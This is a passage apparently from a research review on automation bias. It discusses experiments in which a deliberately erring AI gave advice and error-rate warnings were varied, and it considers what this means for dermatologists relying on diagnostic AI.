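Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. On average, the "20% wrong" group did better than the "80% correct" group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, when people who knew the error rate made fewer mistakes than people given no information. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song, in which either wording made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations than no information did, and the two wordings did not differ in effect.

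The general warning worked in the second experiment. In the third, which used the same procedure, it had almost no effect while the AI was on. People with AI advice misjudged about a third of the affected samples, whether or not they had been warned, while people without it misjudged 4%. The warning may have helped more after the AI was turned off. Warned participants then did about as well as those who had never had AI advice, though their advantage over unwarned participants was not significant either.

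These experiments can't show whether a warning makes people more selective, which would raise the break-even rate. The task was so easy that participants hardly needed the AI's correct advice, and they made few mistakes on the other samples with or without a warning. Caution therefore appeared not to reduce their accuracy on those samples. Dermatologists who start at about 65% accuracy could lose much more accuracy if a warning makes them reject good advice along with bad.

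The results offer some support for the assumption of constant behaviour. In the first experiment, people who had no information still estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. They followed its wrong advice more often in the second half of the AI-assisted phase than in the first, even though it kept making the same mistake. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those with AI advice reported noticing errors. Noticing them was evidently not enough to stop people from following the AI's wrong advice, at least when nobody told them which answers were wrong.

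Telling clinicians how accurate an AI is does not determine how they behave either. The German dermatologists and those in Maron and colleagues' study were both told the AI was about 80% accurate, but their switch rates were very different. None of the three planted-error experiments varied the AI's error rate or what participants knew about it, so how dermatologists would respond to an AI that was wrong 31% of the time remains untested.
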